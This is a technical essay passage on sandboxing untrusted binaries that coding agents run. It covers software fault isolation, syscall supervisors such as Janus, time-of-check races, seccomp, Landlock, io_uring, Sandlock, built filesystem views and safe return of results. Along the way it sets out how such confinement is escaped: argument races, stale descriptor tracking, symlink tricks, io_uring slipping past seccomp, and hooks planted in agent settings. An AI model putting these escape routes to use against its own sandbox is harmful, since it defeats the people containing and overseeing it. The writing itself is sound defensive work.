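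*Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* describes LFI as having very low overhead. Sturm and colleagues say that Native Client and WebAssembly confine programs strongly, but object that such systems either restrict which programs can run or spend substantial time translating them. For an agent that runs each program once, the translation time may well matter more than a small slowdown afterwards.

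### What an agent gives up

The larger drawback of SFI is that it rejects most of the binaries an agent comes across. A precompiled tool from the internet contains ordinary `syscall` instructions and unprotected stores, so it would fail verification even if it were harmless. To use it, someone must either recompile its source for the restricted format or rewrite the binary, and x86 binaries are hard to rewrite reliably because of the scanning problems that affect zpoline.

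How serious this is depends on how the binary reached the agent. If the model wrote the C itself, compiling it for WebAssembly or LFI may require little extra work. A package with source code might also compile, though it may expect system calls, threads or libraries that the host doesn't provide. The method is of little use for a tool that comes only as a binary. An analyst who wants to know what a suspicious file does has to run that exact file, because its author won't supply a version that passes the verifier.

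One prototype agent works within these constraints. Its model can read and edit files, compile Rust code to WebAssembly and run the result, but it has no shell. A compiled program can print output and use the folders that the agent names for that run. It has no network access and can run only a fixed number of WebAssembly instructions, 20 billion by default. The agent's log records which folders each program received, so a reader doesn't need to understand a program's code to see which files it could have changed.

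The prototype can use a small Rust library by downloading its source and compiling it into the program, but it can't use one that runs its own build script or has a long chain of dependencies. The model also can't run the project's existing test tools unless they are available as WebAssembly. These restrictions seem worth accepting for self-contained calculations and data processing, but they would rule out much of what makes a coding agent useful for maintaining a typical large codebase.

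The compiler needs its own protection because it is an ordinary native program that processes untrusted source. Rust, for example, lets source code copy a file's contents into the finished program during compilation. If the compiler can read the user's private files, the source can copy them into the program before any WebAssembly runs. Giving the compiler access only to the project and its libraries prevents this.

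The functions the host provides to the module are also part of the trusted computing base. Suppose one of them saves a block of the module's memory to a file, given the file's name and the block's starting offset and length. The host has to check that the whole block lies inside the module's region and that the module may write to that file. If it omits the first check, the module can use the host to copy out memory that its own instructions can't reach. Each function the host adds to support more software needs similar checks, which neither the masks nor the verifier's proof covers. Because the runtime and the module share a process, a mistake in one of these functions exposes everything that process can access. It is therefore sensible to run the SFI runtime in a separate process that has no credentials and few permissions.

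## What must system-call mediation from outside the process get right?

Putting the supervisor in a separate process keeps the program from tampering with it, which solves the main problem of the in-process tools. But a supervisor outside the process often lacks the information it needs to judge a call. MIT's lecture notes *System call interposition* (2025) list what a single call leaves out. To judge a request to open `x`, the supervisor must know the program's current directory. To judge an operation on file descriptor 5, it must know what the descriptor refers to. If an argument is a memory address, it must read the program's memory at that address. All of this can change while the supervisor is deciding.

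### One call through Janus

Janus was an early sandbox of this kind, and *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes how it worked after several rewrites. A small kernel module intercepted system calls, and a supervisor, which ran as an ordinary process, decided which to allow based on a policy file. At startup the supervisor created a child process, which closed all the files it had inherited. The child loaded the untrusted program only after the supervisor had attached itself to the child.

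Suppose the program tries to open a file named `foo`:

1. The program executes the system-call instruction, and the processor enters the kernel.
2. Because "open" is on Janus's list of sensitive calls, a hook at the kernel's entry point passes control to the module.
3. The module notifies the supervisor and puts the program to sleep.
4. The supervisor wakes up, fetches the details of the call from the module and compares them with the policy.
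5. If the policy permits the call, the kernel carries it out as usual and the program receives a descriptor, the small integer that stands for the open file. Otherwise the module aborts the call and the program receives an error.

A supervisor can skip checking reads and writes on an open file, because the program needed an approved call to get the descriptor. According to the MIT notes, this is possible because Unix separates naming a file from using it. Skipping these checks saves a lot of time, since programs read and write far more often than they open files. Janus also attached itself to any further processes the program started and applied the same policy to them.

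### Five kinds of mistake

The Janus team got many details of this design wrong, though it looks simple. Garfinkel sorted the mistakes into five classes: copying the operating system's state or logic incorrectly, overlooking indirect routes to a resource, allowing race conditions, restricting the wrong part of a complicated interface, and breaking programs by refusing their system calls.

Janus's record of sockets shows how a copy of the kernel's state goes stale. A socket is a program's endpoint for network traffic and, like an open file, has a descriptor. In Garfinkel's example, the policy lets a web server listen on port 80 over TCP, the protocol that carries most web pages, but not over UDP, which sends separate messages. The policy still lets the server create UDP sockets, perhaps to look up host names. Janus recorded each socket's protocol when the program created it and used that record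 for later decisions.

| What the program does | Descriptor 7 in the kernel | Descriptor 7 in Janus's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a UDP socket and receives descriptor 6 | Unused | Unused |
| Creates a TCP socket and receives descriptor 7 | TCP | TCP |
| Closes descriptor 7 | Unused | TCP |
| Uses the `dup2` call to make 7 a second name for socket 6 | UDP | TCP |
| Asks to attach descriptor 7 to port 80 | UDP | TCP, so Janus permits it |

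Janus didn't track `dup2`, so its record of a socket's protocol stayed the same when the call changed the kernel's state. Other calls also duplicate descriptors, so rather than add `dup2` to the list of tracked calls, the team changed Janus to query the kernel for the socket's protocol each time it was needed. Experienced Unix programmers had written the original code and others had reviewed it, but nobody noticed the flaw until a rewrite several years later.

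Copying the kernel's logic is just as risky. To apply a rule about `/tmp/foo`, Janus had to work out whether a request for `../foo` meant the same file. The answer depends on links and on the program's current and root directories. It can also depend on which process looks up the name. `/proc/self` refers to the process that looks it up, so a supervisor that resolves it finds information about itself instead of the untrusted program. Janus's own path code missed some of these cases. The team replaced it with a call to the kernel's path code, made on behalf of the untrusted program, which removed several hundred lines from the supervisor.

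Indirect routes are hard to list because they often involve calls that seem unrelated to the resource. A program forbidden to open files can still create one by crashing, if the system saves a copy of its memory to disk. Two sandboxed processes can pass open descriptors through a local socket. If one can read private data and the other can use the network, they can leak the data together while each obeys its own policy. Services outside the sandbox may also do things for the program that it can't do itself. Garfinkel's example is a service that looks up user accounts, but a developer's machine may have a far more powerful one, such as a container service with administrator rights. A sandbox needs to block the local sockets of such services as well as the files behind them.

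The team's attempts to deal with symbolic links, files that redirect to another path, show how easily a program can get around a restriction. They considered forbidding the program to create links to files outside its permissions, but it could still use unsafe links that already existed. Forbidding it to rename links didn't help, because it could rename the folder that contained one. Refusing to open a path that ended in a link didn't block links in the middle of the path. Garfinkel concluded that blocking selected calls couldn't solve the problem in general. Linux has since added `openat2`, a version of `open` with an option to refuse links anywhere in the path. This works because the kernel applies the rule while it follows the path.

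Refusing a call can also make a harmless program dangerous. Some servers start with administrator rights and then call `setuid` to give them up. If the sandbox refuses `setuid` and the server ignores the error, the server keeps running with full rights. Garfinkel quickly found this flaw in several common FreeBSD services. He recommends allowing calls that reduce a program's rights, or stopping the program. Where possible, he prefers to give the program its own copy of the resource the call would affect, so the call succeeds without affecting anything else.

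### The time-of-check race

When the binary is hostile, races are the most serious of Garfinkel's classes, because an attacker can write a program to cause them. Suppose a program has two threads, which share memory. One thread asks to open a file and gives the address of the file's name. The kernel pauses that thread while the supervisor reads the name, finds it on the permitted list and approves the call. The kernel then reads the name again to carry out the call. If the other thread has changed the name in the meantime, the kernel opens a file that the supervisor never approved.

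Even if the text in memory stays the same, a link can change its target, another process can move a folder, and a second thread can change the current folder or replace a descriptor. Any of these changes can invalidate a decision that was correct when the supervisor made it.

In *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, Watson (2007) tested how much this matters in practice by attacking three systems that wrapped checks around system calls: the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit (GSWTK), Systrace and CerbNG. Systrace shipped with OpenBSD and NetBSD and closely resembled Janus in design. Watson defeated checks in all three systems, and every attempt to win the races succeeded.

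Of the 23 GSWTK wrappers he considered, 16 had at least one such flaw. He tested some of these and found the rest by reading the code. Wrappers that used only the call's number, or the kernel's own record of the process's rights, didn't have the problem. He also bypassed a Systrace policy that restricted a program's network address. A race can also mislead a supervisor that only monitors calls. He made an audit tool log one command while the system ran another.

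The time between the check and the use depended on where the check ran. GSWTK worked entirely inside the kernel, and its gap was often 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or about 2 to 5 microseconds on Watson's machine. Systrace consulted a separate process, which lengthened the gap to more than 100,000 cycles. But the shorter gap gave no measurable protection. A single-core machine doesn't prevent the race either, because the kernel sometimes has to wait for the disk in the middle of a call, and another thread can run while it waits.

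Watson says wrappers are misleadingly similar to the reference monitor described earlier. A wrapper appears to meet all three of Anderson's conditions, since it runs in the kernel's protected memory, every call goes through it, and it is fairly small. But the wrapper checks one copy of the arguments and the kernel acts on another, so the wrapper hasn't really checked the access that takes place.

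### Why the obvious repairs fall short

The mediator could make the memory holding the arguments read-only during the call, but legitimate programs often keep unrelated data on the same page. Another thread that writes to that data would then fail unexpectedly. CerbNG tried this approach, and Watson found several mistakes in its implementation. Systrace could move the arguments to a reserved area of the process's memory, but threads share that area too, so another thread could still change them.

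Janus's kernel module instead copied the arguments into kernel memory once and made both the supervisor and the kernel use that copy. The copying took up about a quarter of the module's code, which was under 2,000 lines. It prevents changes to an argument's text, but the same file name can still come to refer to a different file. Janus still couldn't support multithreaded programs, because threads also share their current directory and file descriptors.

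A supervisor that uses ptrace has the same difficulty. It can stop the calling thread and read its memory, but the kernel reads the arguments again after the thread resumes. Other threads, or other processes that share the memory, can change the arguments in between. Janus first used ptrace on Linux, but ptrace's limitations led the team to write the kernel module instead. A supervisor could close this gap by stopping every thread and process that can access the memory, but it would have to find them all, including any created during the search.

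Watson saw two sounder designs. In one, the supervisor carries out the operation itself, using its own copy of the arguments, and returns the result. In the other, the kernel makes the check once it has identified the file or process and can hold a lock on it. Linux now offers both, along with a simpler filter that avoids the race by never reading the process's memory.

### What a seccomp filter can see

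Seccomp attaches a small program, called a filter, to a process. For each system call, the kernel gives the filter the call's number and the contents of the argument registers, and the filter returns a verdict such as "allow" or "fail with an error". The kernel copies these values when the call begins, so other threads can't change them afterwards. If an argument is a memory address, the filter can't read what is stored there. According to *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* in the Linux kernel documentation, this restriction protects filters from time-of-check races.

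A system-call filter can't read the memory that a call's arguments point to, which limits what it can decide. The call that creates a socket takes the type of network as a number, so a filter can permit local sockets and refuse internet ones. The call that connects a socket takes the address of a block of memory containing the destination, so a filter can only permit all connections or none. The same applies to opening files by name. The kernel documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a way to expose less of the kernel, to be used alongside other mechanisms.

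A filter must also cover every way of making a call. On a typical x86-64 system, a 64-bit program can use the older 32-bit entry to the kernel, where the numbers have different meanings. Call number 2, for instance, is "open" in the 64-bit convention and "fork", which creates a process, in the 32-bit one. A filter that only compares numbers would confuse the two. The kernel tells the filter which convention the program used, and a careful filter checks this first and refuses any convention it doesn't expect. (A third convention, x32, differs from the normal one only by a marker bit in the call number, so it needs a check of its own.)

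New system calls cause a similar problem. The older call for creating processes and threads, `clone`, passes its options in a register that a filter can read, but the newer `clone3` keeps them in memory, where the same filter can't inspect them. A list of permitted calls is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it blocks any call that didn't exist when the list was written. However, new software may stop working until somebody updates the list.

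### Landlock checks inside the kernel

Landlock checks access inside the kernel's file and network code, as Watson wanted. The check comes after the kernel has worked out which file a path leads to, so the kernel doesn't read the name a second time. A process lists the kinds of action to restrict, such as writing files or connecting over TCP, and then adds exceptions for particular folders or ports. Once the process activates these rules, the kernel denies every listed action that has no exception.

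A process doesn't need administrator rights to apply Landlock rules to itself, and it can't undo them. New processes and threads inherit the rules, and any rules they add can only restrict them further (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). These properties make Landlock well suited to an agent's sandbox, where a trusted launcher can apply the rules to a child process just before the child loads the hostile binary.

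What Landlock can restrict depends on the kernel, which reports a Landlock version number. Landlock appeared in Linux 5.13, and later versions filled important gaps. Ordinary file permissions and other protections still apply in the cases below.

| Landlock version | What earlier versions could not restrict |
|---|---|
| 3 | Cutting existing files short |
| 4 | Which TCP ports a program uses |
| 5 | Special commands to devices |
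| 6 | Signals to outside processes, and connections to local sockets without a file name |
| 9 | Connections to local sockets with a file name |
| 10 | Which UDP ports a program uses |

Salaün recommends that programs use whatever the kernel supports, and his sample code continues even if Landlock is missing. This is sensible for a document viewer that restricts itself as a precaution, since its users would still want it to work on an older machine. But a hostile binary should not run if a protection is missing.

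Even the latest version of Landlock leaves gaps. Its network rules name ports but not hosts, so permission to use port 443 allows connections to nearly every website. It doesn't affect access to files that were already open. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* page also lists several calls it can't yet restrict, which read or change information about a file, such as its size and permissions. The page describes newer rules for namespaces and for capabilities, which are separate portions of the administrator's power. Without such rules, an ordinary process may be able to create a user namespace in which it has every capability. Those capabilities apply only inside the namespace, but they let the process reach more of the kernel's code, which may contain flaws.

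### Passing a call to a supervisor

Some decisions about whether to allow a call depend on more than a port number or a folder. For these, seccomp's user notification feature can pause the call and notify a supervisor, which can then read the program's memory and look up anything else it needs. This resembles Janus but needs no custom kernel module.

The supervisor can either give the kernel a result to return to the program without carrying out the call, or tell the kernel to continue with the call. If told to continue, the kernel reads the arguments from memory again, which brings back the time-of-check race. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that for this reason the mechanism "can not be used to implement a security policy". A supervisor should let a call continue only if some other protection would block it if its arguments were changed to something unsafe.

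The supervisor is meant to perform the operation on the program's behalf. If the program wants to open a file, the supervisor can open it and have the kernel place the resulting descriptor in the program. This removes the race in the arguments, because the kernel acts on the supervisor's copy. A design can therefore be secure despite the manual's warning, as long as the supervisor never approves a call based on memory that the kernel will read again.

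The supervisor must still handle calls that end before it has finished with them. A signal may interrupt the paused call, and the program can then reuse the memory that held the arguments. The program may also exit, and a new process may receive its process ID. After each read of the program's memory, the supervisor must check with the kernel that the call is still waiting before it uses the result. If it performs a slow operation, such as waiting for a connection, it must also detect when the call has been interrupted, or it may hold on to a port that the program needs.

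More generally, the supervisor usually has more rights than the program, so a mistake in its checks can give the program access it could not have obtained directly. For example, if the supervisor resolves file names itself, all of Garfinkel's warnings about paths apply again.

A supervisor crash is less worrying. In the manual's example program, once the supervisor has stopped, a call that needs its approval fails with an error without reaching the kernel's normal code.

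### Requests that are not system calls

System-call mediation assumes that the program makes a system call for each operation. This isn't true with io_uring, a Linux interface for fast input and output. The program writes requests, such as opening a file or connecting a socket, into a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel, and the kernel carries them out. One system call can start many requests, and in one mode a kernel thread watches the queue, so the program does not need a call for each new batch.

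Seccomp can't see the individual requests a program makes through io_uring. LWN, a Linux news site, concludes that a program with access to io_uring can almost certainly get around its seccomp sandbox. Axboe (2026), who maintains io_uring, acknowledged in *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* that software such as Docker, which relies on filtering system calls, could do little except disable io_uring entirely. In February 2026, viyatb-oai patched one coding agent's Linux sandbox (apparently OpenAI's Codex, judging by the file paths) to do this. The three-line patch, *block io_uring syscalls in no-network seccomp policy*, refuses all three io_uring calls under the policy that forbids network access.

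Kernel developers added a better remedy during the development of Linux 7.0, according to the Linux kernel's commit log. A process can now attach filters to io_uring requests themselves. The proposal, *io_uring cBPF filter support* (2026), explains that the filters receive data the kernel has already copied, which avoids the time-of-check race. Child processes inherit the filters, and filters added later can only tighten the restrictions.

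io_uring's BPF filters can allow or deny a request but can't pass it to a supervisor or change its result. They also receive little of each request's data. For a file open, *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)* in the Linux man-pages specifies three eight-byte values, too little space for a typical path. Landlock's file rules still apply, because io_uring opens files through the same kernel code as the ordinary call. Blocking io_uring remains the simplest choice for an agent's sandbox, and most programs that can use it will fall back to ordinary calls.

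### How Sandlock divides the work

Sandlock, which Wang and Zheng described in May 2026, combines Landlock, seccomp filters and user notification in roughly 7,000 lines of Rust. It was designed with Garfinkel's pitfalls in mind, and its main principle is to make each decision at the earliest point where the answer is certain. The kernel enforces decisions that can be made before the program starts. Landlock restricts folders, TCP ports and some communication between processes, and a seccomp filter blocks dangerous calls that Landlock doesn't cover. Only decisions that depend on what happens during the run go to Sandlock's supervisor. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide without a race, Sandlock refuses the call.

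The order of events at startup also matters. Sandlock creates a child process, which applies the restrictions to itself and then waits for the supervisor to signal that it is ready. The child loads the untrusted program only after that signal, so no hostile code runs unsupervised.

A rule that permits connections to one particular host shows how the runtime part works:

1. The program writes the destination's address into its memory and calls `connect`. The seccomp filter sends the call to the supervisor, and the kernel pauses the calling thread.
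2. The supervisor copies the address once and confirms that the call is still waiting.
3. It compares its copy with the permitted addresses. Sandlock looked these up from their host names at startup, so a later change to the name records has no effect.
4. It obtains a duplicate of the program's socket. The duplicate refers to the same underlying socket, just as descriptors 6 and 7 did in the Janus example.
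5. It connects the duplicate, using its own copy of the address, and has the kernel report the result to the program.

If the program overwrites the address after the second step, the connection still goes to the same place, because the supervisor never lets the original call continue and the kernel never reads the program's copy.

Starting a new program is harder because the `execve` call replaces the program in the process that makes it. The supervisor can't do this on the program's behalf, so it has to let the call continue. If the agent's software needs to inspect the command's arguments, Sandlock first freezes every thread and process that could change them. It finds these through the kernel's process list and stops them with ptrace. It also intercepts the creation of new processes, so that none can start running before the supervisor is tracking it. These runtime checks don't include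 paths, because Landlock already handles them.

The agent's software can also tighten the policy during a run. If installing a package requires the network but the tests that follow do not, the software can withdraw network access when the test program starts, without restarting anything. This reduces what a hostile package can do during the tests, although the package could already have used the network during installation.

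Sandlock's design handles the races well, but its seccomp filter blocks or redirects certain calls and lets the rest through. This is convenient for developer tools, though a new system call in a future kernel would be permitted until somebody added it to the filter. Sandlock also accepts kernels that only support Landlock version 6, which can't restrict connections to local sockets with a file name. On such a kernel, the supervisor or some other protection has to stop the program from reaching the host's services through those sockets.

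Wang and Zheng's statement that Landlock doesn't cover UDP is also out of date. Sandlock sends permitted UDP traffic through its supervisor for this reason. With Landlock version 10, the kernel could enforce UDP rules that depend only on the port, and the supervisor would be needed only for rules about particular hosts.

### What Sandlock's speed tests measured

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a computer with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. Over 20 runs after a warm-up, `/bin/echo`, which just prints its arguments, took a median of about 6 milliseconds under Sandlock, of which Sandlock added about 5. Docker, in its usual mode with administrator rights, took about 44 times as long. For an agent that runs dozens of commands a minute, Sandlock's delay is too small to notice.

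They also tested Redis with 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients, and took the median of five runs.

| Measure | Without a sandbox | Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 |
| Time within which 99 percent of requests finished | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms |

Docker reached about 76 percent of the throughput measured without a sandbox. The differences between Sandlock and no sandbox are within the normal variation between runs.

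This is a good result for rules that the kernel enforces, but it is little evidence of the supervisor's speed. The Redis test used Sandlock's default static rules, so the supervisor had almost nothing to do once Redis was listening for clients. In a separate test, the supervisor handled every message between two sandboxed programs. The median time for a 256-byte message and its reply rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, and the slowest 1 percent took at least 114 microseconds instead of 33. Docker added no measurable delay in that test because it leaves established connections to the kernel.

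An extra 35 microseconds is negligible for a request to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second, but it would matter for a program that exchanges thousands of small messages with a local database. Supervision also slows process creation, mostly because of the ptrace step. In a test of 1,000 processes, each took about 530 microseconds to create. A large software build, which creates many processes and opens many files, would be a more revealing test than Redis. Wang and Zheng report that `make`, `pytest` and other common tools ran unmodified, but they leave a systematic study of compatibility for later.

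### What Sandlock excludes

Wang and Zheng's threat model excludes kernel vulnerabilities, side channels and deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources, all of which a hostile binary may use.

A program can exhaust kernel memory using only permitted calls, because the kernel uses memory to keep track of things like open files and sockets. The supervisor can miss this memory use when it counts only the program's own requests. Refusing forbidden calls also doesn't stop side channels, because they don't need those calls.

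Kernel vulnerabilities are the most serious of the exclusions. Sandlock blocks some system calls, which keeps the program from reaching some kernel flaws, but the host kernel still handles the many calls that ordinary software needs. A flaw in the code that handles one of those calls could give the program control of the kernel, which also enforces the Landlock rules, runs the seccomp filters and protects the supervisor's memory.

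## Which files should it see, and how is that enforced?

A supervisor that handles every system call correctly still needs a policy to enforce. A file policy can take two forms. A full view shows the program the host's whole file tree and blocks certain paths. A built view starts empty and adds only what the job needs.

Letting a program see every file takes almost no work. In one of ArchWiki's examples for bubblewrap, a small Linux sandboxing tool, a single option makes the entire host file tree visible but read-only. Ordinary software runs straight away because the files it needs are there. But the program can also read the user's private keys, browser cookies and other projects, unless someone has remembered to block each one.

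A built view fails more safely than a full view with some folders blocked. Suppose the defender blocks `.ssh` and `.aws`, two folders that hold keys, and a month later the user installs a tool that saves its password in `.newtool`. A hostile binary with the full view can read the password without anyone noticing, but a built view doesn't include the folder. The typical mistake with a built view is to leave out a file that the job needs, in which case the job fails with "no such file" and somebody adds it.

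NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* requires blocking writes outside the workspace but only recommends blocking reads. That is reasonable for its main concern, prompt injection, if a strict network policy keeps stolen data on the machine. A sandbox for a hostile binary should block reads as strictly as writes, because the binary can also leak anything it reads through its output or a covert channel.

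Landlock can also enforce a list of permitted folders, and it makes a good second layer. On its own, it still lets a program learn a blocked file's size and permissions, whereas the program can learn nothing about a file that is missing from its view of the filesystem.

### Building the view

Linux arranges all files in one tree. Mounting attaches a file system, such as a disk, to a folder in that tree, and a bind mount makes an existing file or folder appear in a second place. A mount namespace gives a group of processes its own list of mounts. A launcher can use these to build the view before it loads the hostile binary:

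1. It creates a new mount namespace. This hides nothing yet, because the namespace starts with a copy of the existing mount list, as the Linux manual's *mount_namespaces(7)* page explains. The launcher also marks the mounts as private. Most systems mark them as shared by default, so a disk that the user plugs in later could otherwise appear inside the sandbox.
2. It mounts an empty file system, held in memory, which will become the sandbox's root folder.
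3. It bind-mounts the system files that the job needs, such as compilers and libraries, and makes them read-only.
4. It bind-mounts one writable folder, the workspace.
5. It sets flags on these mounts that disable device files and set-user-ID programs.
6. It mounts a new `/proc`, the folder in which Linux publishes information about running processes.
7. It makes the empty file system the root with the `pivot_root` call, and unmounts the old root. It then closes any files it still has open, gives up its privileges and loads the binary.

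Bubblewrap works in roughly this way. According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)* manual page, its root is invisible from the host and disappears when the last process in the sandbox exits, which also helps with clean disposal. For compiling and testing a small C project, the finished view might look like this:

| Path in the sandbox | What is there | Access |
|---|---|---|
| `/usr` | The host's compilers and libraries | Read and run |
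| `/etc` | A few files written for the sandbox, such as a list of users | Read |
| `/work` | A copy of the project | Read, write and run |
| `/tmp` | An empty folder in memory, with a size limit | Read and write |
| `/dev` | A few harmless devices, such as `/dev/null` | Read and write |
| `/proc` | Information about the sandbox's own processes | Mostly read |
| `/home` | An empty folder | Read |

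The flags in step 5 guard against device files and set-user-ID programs, both of which can give a hostile binary access it shouldn't have. A device file gives direct access to hardware, so a program that could open the disk's device file might read every file on the disk, whatever the permissions. The launcher disables all device files except the few in `/dev`. A set-user-ID program runs with its owner's rights, usually the administrator's, no matter who starts it. Changing a password needs this, but a flaw in such a program could give the hostile binary administrator rights. bubblewrap also stops these programs from gaining their owner's rights by setting `no_new_privs`, which every child process inherits. NanoClaw, an agent system that runs each agent in a Docker container, uses the same setting and removes the set-user-ID mark from the standard programs in its container image.

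A third flag, `noexec`, stops programs on a mount from running. It is of little use on the workspace, where the agent has to run what it compiles.

The sandbox needs its own `/proc` because the host's has a folder for every process. Depending on the host's settings, a program may be able to read the environment variables of the user's other processes there, and developers often keep passwords in these variables. The folders also contain links that lead straight to a process's open files and can point outside the sandbox. With a new process namespace, a new `/proc` lists only the sandbox's processes.

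A hostile binary may try to undo this setup by creating its own user namespace and using the capabilities it gains there. In that less privileged namespace, the kernel locks the read-only, `nosuid` and `noexec` flags and prevents the program from unmounting an inherited mount individually to see what lies underneath. These locks apply only between a more privileged namespace and a less privileged one, so if the launcher doesn't drop its privileges in step 7, the binary can change the mounts directly.

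### Why chroot alone isn't enough

According to the Linux manual's *chroot(2)* page, the much older `chroot` call is not meant for any security purpose, although it appears to do the same job in one step. It changes the folder that a process treats as `/`, so that `/etc` then refers to a folder inside the new root. According to the same page, the call "changes an ingredient in the pathname resolution process and does nothing else".

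After `chroot`, the host's files stay mounted in the process's namespace, and a relative path may still reach them. The process keeps its open files and its current folder, which can lie outside the new root. If somebody on the host moves a folder out of the new root while the process is working in it, the process moves out too. A process with administrator rights can get out on its own.

After a launcher calls `pivot_root` and unmounts the old root, the namespace no longer contains the host's file tree. In *Securing agents*, a developer's blog post, a test program escaped a chroot but found none of the host's files when it ran after these two steps. Files that were already open remain usable with either method, so the launcher has to close them.

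### When a name leads somewhere else

Symbolic links caused Garfinkel's team a lot of trouble because their supervisor had to work out where each path led. A view of the filesystem built for the sandbox removes much of that problem. If the binary creates a link to the user's private key, the kernel looks for the key inside the sandbox and doesn't find it.

Files hidden from the binary can still leak when a trusted program outside the sandbox follows a path that the binary controls. For example, the binary could replace `result.txt` in the workspace with a link to the private key. The agent's supervisor has access to the real key, so when it opens `result.txt`, it reads the key and passes it on as the result.

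The `openat2` call prevents this by confining the lookup to a fixed folder. The supervisor opens the workspace folder once and asks for `result.txt` beneath it. The call fails if any step of the path leads outside. It also returns an error if something is moving folders at the same time and the kernel can't rule out an escape, in which case the supervisor can try again. Other options refuse the special links in `/proc` or any step onto a different mount. These checks are easy to get wrong, and the Linux manual's *openat2(2)* page mentions a bug that made FreeBSD's original version effectively insecure. The options protect only the program that uses them, since a hostile binary can still call the ordinary `open`.

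A hard link is a second name for the same file, so a rule that blocks one name leaves the other open, and an option that refuses symbolic links doesn't detect it. Some package managers save disk space by hard-linking files from a shared store into each project. If the launcher mounts such a project directly as the workspace, a binary that changes one of these files also changes it for every other project that links to it. Giving the sandbox a separate copy of the project avoids this.

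Rules are more reliable when they refer to the file or folder itself rather than its name. To create a Landlock rule, the launcher opens a folder and gives the kernel the resulting descriptor, so the rule still applies if somebody renames the folder.

If a sandbox starts with a view of the whole filesystem, mounts can only partly restrict it. A launcher can hide a secret file by mounting an empty one over it, but Linux removes the mount if a process outside the sandbox's mount namespace deletes or renames the secret file. Many programs save a file by writing a new version and renaming it over the old one, so the new version could become visible in the sandbox the next time the user saves the secret file.

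NanoClaw has to trust names at one point, when somebody asks it to add a host folder to a container. It follows the links in the folder's path and compares the result with an allowlist stored where the agents can't edit it. If the list is missing, NanoClaw adds no folders. This order is sound as long as nothing untrusted can change the path between the check and the mount.

The local sockets of the host's services also appear in the file tree. Making a socket's folder read-only doesn't stop a program from connecting and sending requests, so the launcher should leave such sockets out of the view. They are easy to overlook when the launcher mounts a whole folder, such as `/run`, to provide one harmless file.

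### Capturing the writes

A program can still wreck the one folder it is allowed to write to. Copy-on-write avoids this by storing changes separately and leaving the original files alone until somebody accepts the changes.

An overlay file system does this in the kernel. It combines a read-only lower layer, such as the project, with an empty upper layer. When a program first changes a file, the kernel copies the file to the upper layer and changes the copy. The kernel also records deletions in the upper layer. Discarding that layer undoes these changes and deletions.

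Sandlock produces the same effect without a mount namespace. Its supervisor intercepts the calls that open, delete, rename and list files, redirects writes to an upper folder and merges the two layers when the program lists a folder. Afterwards the user can commit the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection, and a dry run shows what would change. But the supervisor has to reproduce much of what a file system does, the kind of copying Garfinkel warned about, and it delays each intercepted call. Wang and Zheng offer a second version based on BranchFS, a separate copy-on-write file system, which avoids that delay and can limit how much a program writes. They did not publish speed tests of either version.

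A virtual machine can capture writes at a lower level. The guest writes to a virtual disk, and the host stores the changed blocks without interpreting them as files. Deleting those blocks removes everything the guest wrote. The host shouldn't mount the disk to collect the results, because a hostile program that controls the guest can write any bytes to the disk, and the host's kernel would have to parse them. Instead, the guest can send its output over a simple channel, or a second virtual machine can read the disk.

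| Method | Who tracks the changes | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay file system | The host's kernel | Fast, and works with ordinary programs | Needs a mount, and exposes more kernel code |
| Sandlock's default workspace | The supervisor | Needs no special rights or mount namespace | The supervisor must handle every relevant call correctly |
| Disposable disk | The virtual machine's host software | The host never has to follow the guest's file names | Harder to review changes file by file |

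None of these methods can take back data that has already left the machine. Wang and Zheng suggest holding back outgoing web requests until the user commits, but Sandlock doesn't do this yet. This approach wouldn't work for a program that needs a reply before it can continue.

### Bringing results back

A file can be harmless in the sandbox but dangerous on the host. A command in `.zshrc` does nothing in a sandbox where nobody opens zsh, but on the host it runs the next time the user opens a terminal. NVIDIA notes that changes to `.gitconfig` or `.curlrc` can send data to an attacker's server, and that a fake `python` in `.local/bin` may run in place of the real one. NanoClaw blocks mounting `.local/bin` into a container for a similar reason, and users can't remove that rule.

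A built view keeps these files out of reach, but the workspace also contains dangerous files. Many coding agents read settings from the project folder, which can include hooks, commands that the agent's software runs at certain moments, such as when the user submits a prompt. Hooks often run outside the sandbox, so a binary that can write one may be able to run commands on the host. If the hook ends up in the project's Git repository, it can affect everyone who clones the repository.

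NVIDIA recommends blocking all writes to agent configuration files, including those in the workspace. It says the agent's software should not let the user approve exceptions, and that only the user should change these files, by editing them directly.

This is a good rule, but it depends on a list of file names, and the next agent product will add new ones. Read-only mounts can't fully enforce it because the binary might create a settings file that didn't exist when the sandbox started, so the supervisor should check again when it copies changes back. The rule also can't cover build scripts and tests, since the job may be to edit them. A user who later runs `make` on the host will run whatever the binary left in the build script, so someone has to review the changes first or the project has to stay in a sandbox.

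Many jobs only need to return an answer, and for these the supervisor can be much stricter:

1. Before the run, it decides which files it will accept, such as `result.json`, and it ignores everything else.
2. After the last process in the sandbox has ended, it opens each file beneath the output folder and refuses links. It uses a non-blocking open and rejects anything except an ordinary file, because a named pipe could keep it waiting forever.
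3. It copies the contents into a new file with ordinary permissions, and stops at a fixed number of bytes.
4. A parser in a second sandbox, with no network and no secrets, checks the format and passes on only the expected fields.

Plain text or JSON with a few fixed fields is the best format. An archive is much riskier because each entry has its own file name, which may point outside the folder where the host unpacks the archive. Valid JSON can still contain instructions aimed at the agent's model, so the agent has to treat the text as untrusted.

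### Testing file lists on real parsers

The second sandbox is useful because programs that parse complicated files often have serious flaws. *NatiSand* (Abbadini, Facchinetti and colleagues, 2023) collects 32 severe vulnerabilities in native programs and libraries that web applications use. Many were in tools that unpack archives or process images, video and PDFs. Twenty-five of the 32 let an attacker run code, four allowed overwriting files, and three exposed local files.

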